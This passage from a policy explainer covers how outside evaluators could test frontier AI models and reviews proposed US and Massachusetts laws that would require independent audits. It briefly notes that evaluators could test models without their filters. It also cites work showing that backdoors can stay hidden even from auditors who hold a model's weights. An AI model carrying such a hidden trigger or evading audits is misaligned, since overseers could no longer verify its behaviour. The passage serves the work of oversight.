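An evaluator could work on the original model without taking its weights away, given supervised access through the restricted interfaces or secure rooms that Casper and colleagues describe. Tlaie and Farrell prefer evaluations at the developer's offices but considered them unfeasible in 2025. Remote access creates risks of theft and tampering, which they propose reducing with secure computing environments and confidentiality agreements. They cite as a precedent the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires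 very large online platforms to undergo audits with access to their source code and relevant data.

With this access, an evaluator could disable a component of the closed model to test whether that component causes a refusal, or fine-tune the model to look for a latent capability.

An evaluator working inside the company could also learn which filters and instructions surround the model, test the model without them, and check that customers receive the version being tested. The evaluator could also examine models before release, when an outsider has no answers to train a surrogate on.

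*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before the US Congress that would require some form of outside evaluation. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations instead. All three would let the government block dangerous models.

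| Arrangement | Claims it could support that a surrogate can't | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised access to internals | Why the original refused, and what fine-tuning brings out in it | Whether customers get the same model |
| Evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act | How the model behaves without its filters, what customers get, and how unreleased models behave | Reasons and latent capabilities, unless the evaluators can also use the internals |
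| Independent verification organisations, as in the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Any of these, if the organisations get the necessary access | Whatever the access rules exclude |

None of these arrangements could prove that no prompt gets a model to write malware. An auditor with the weights can search more thoroughly for hidden triggers, but Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction shows that, at least for simple networks, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who has the weights.

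The bills' supporters present outside checks as ordinary regulation. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announces the SAFE AI Act's outline. But people disagree about whom to trust with these checks. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some third-party evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. An evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays has a different conflict of interest. This conflict may soon become a practical concern, because the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

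Legislation will take longer, since most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, and so far it has only one Republican backer. In Massachusetts, the state Senate has passed a bill requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House version omits this requirement and that the two chambers have until 5 January to agree.
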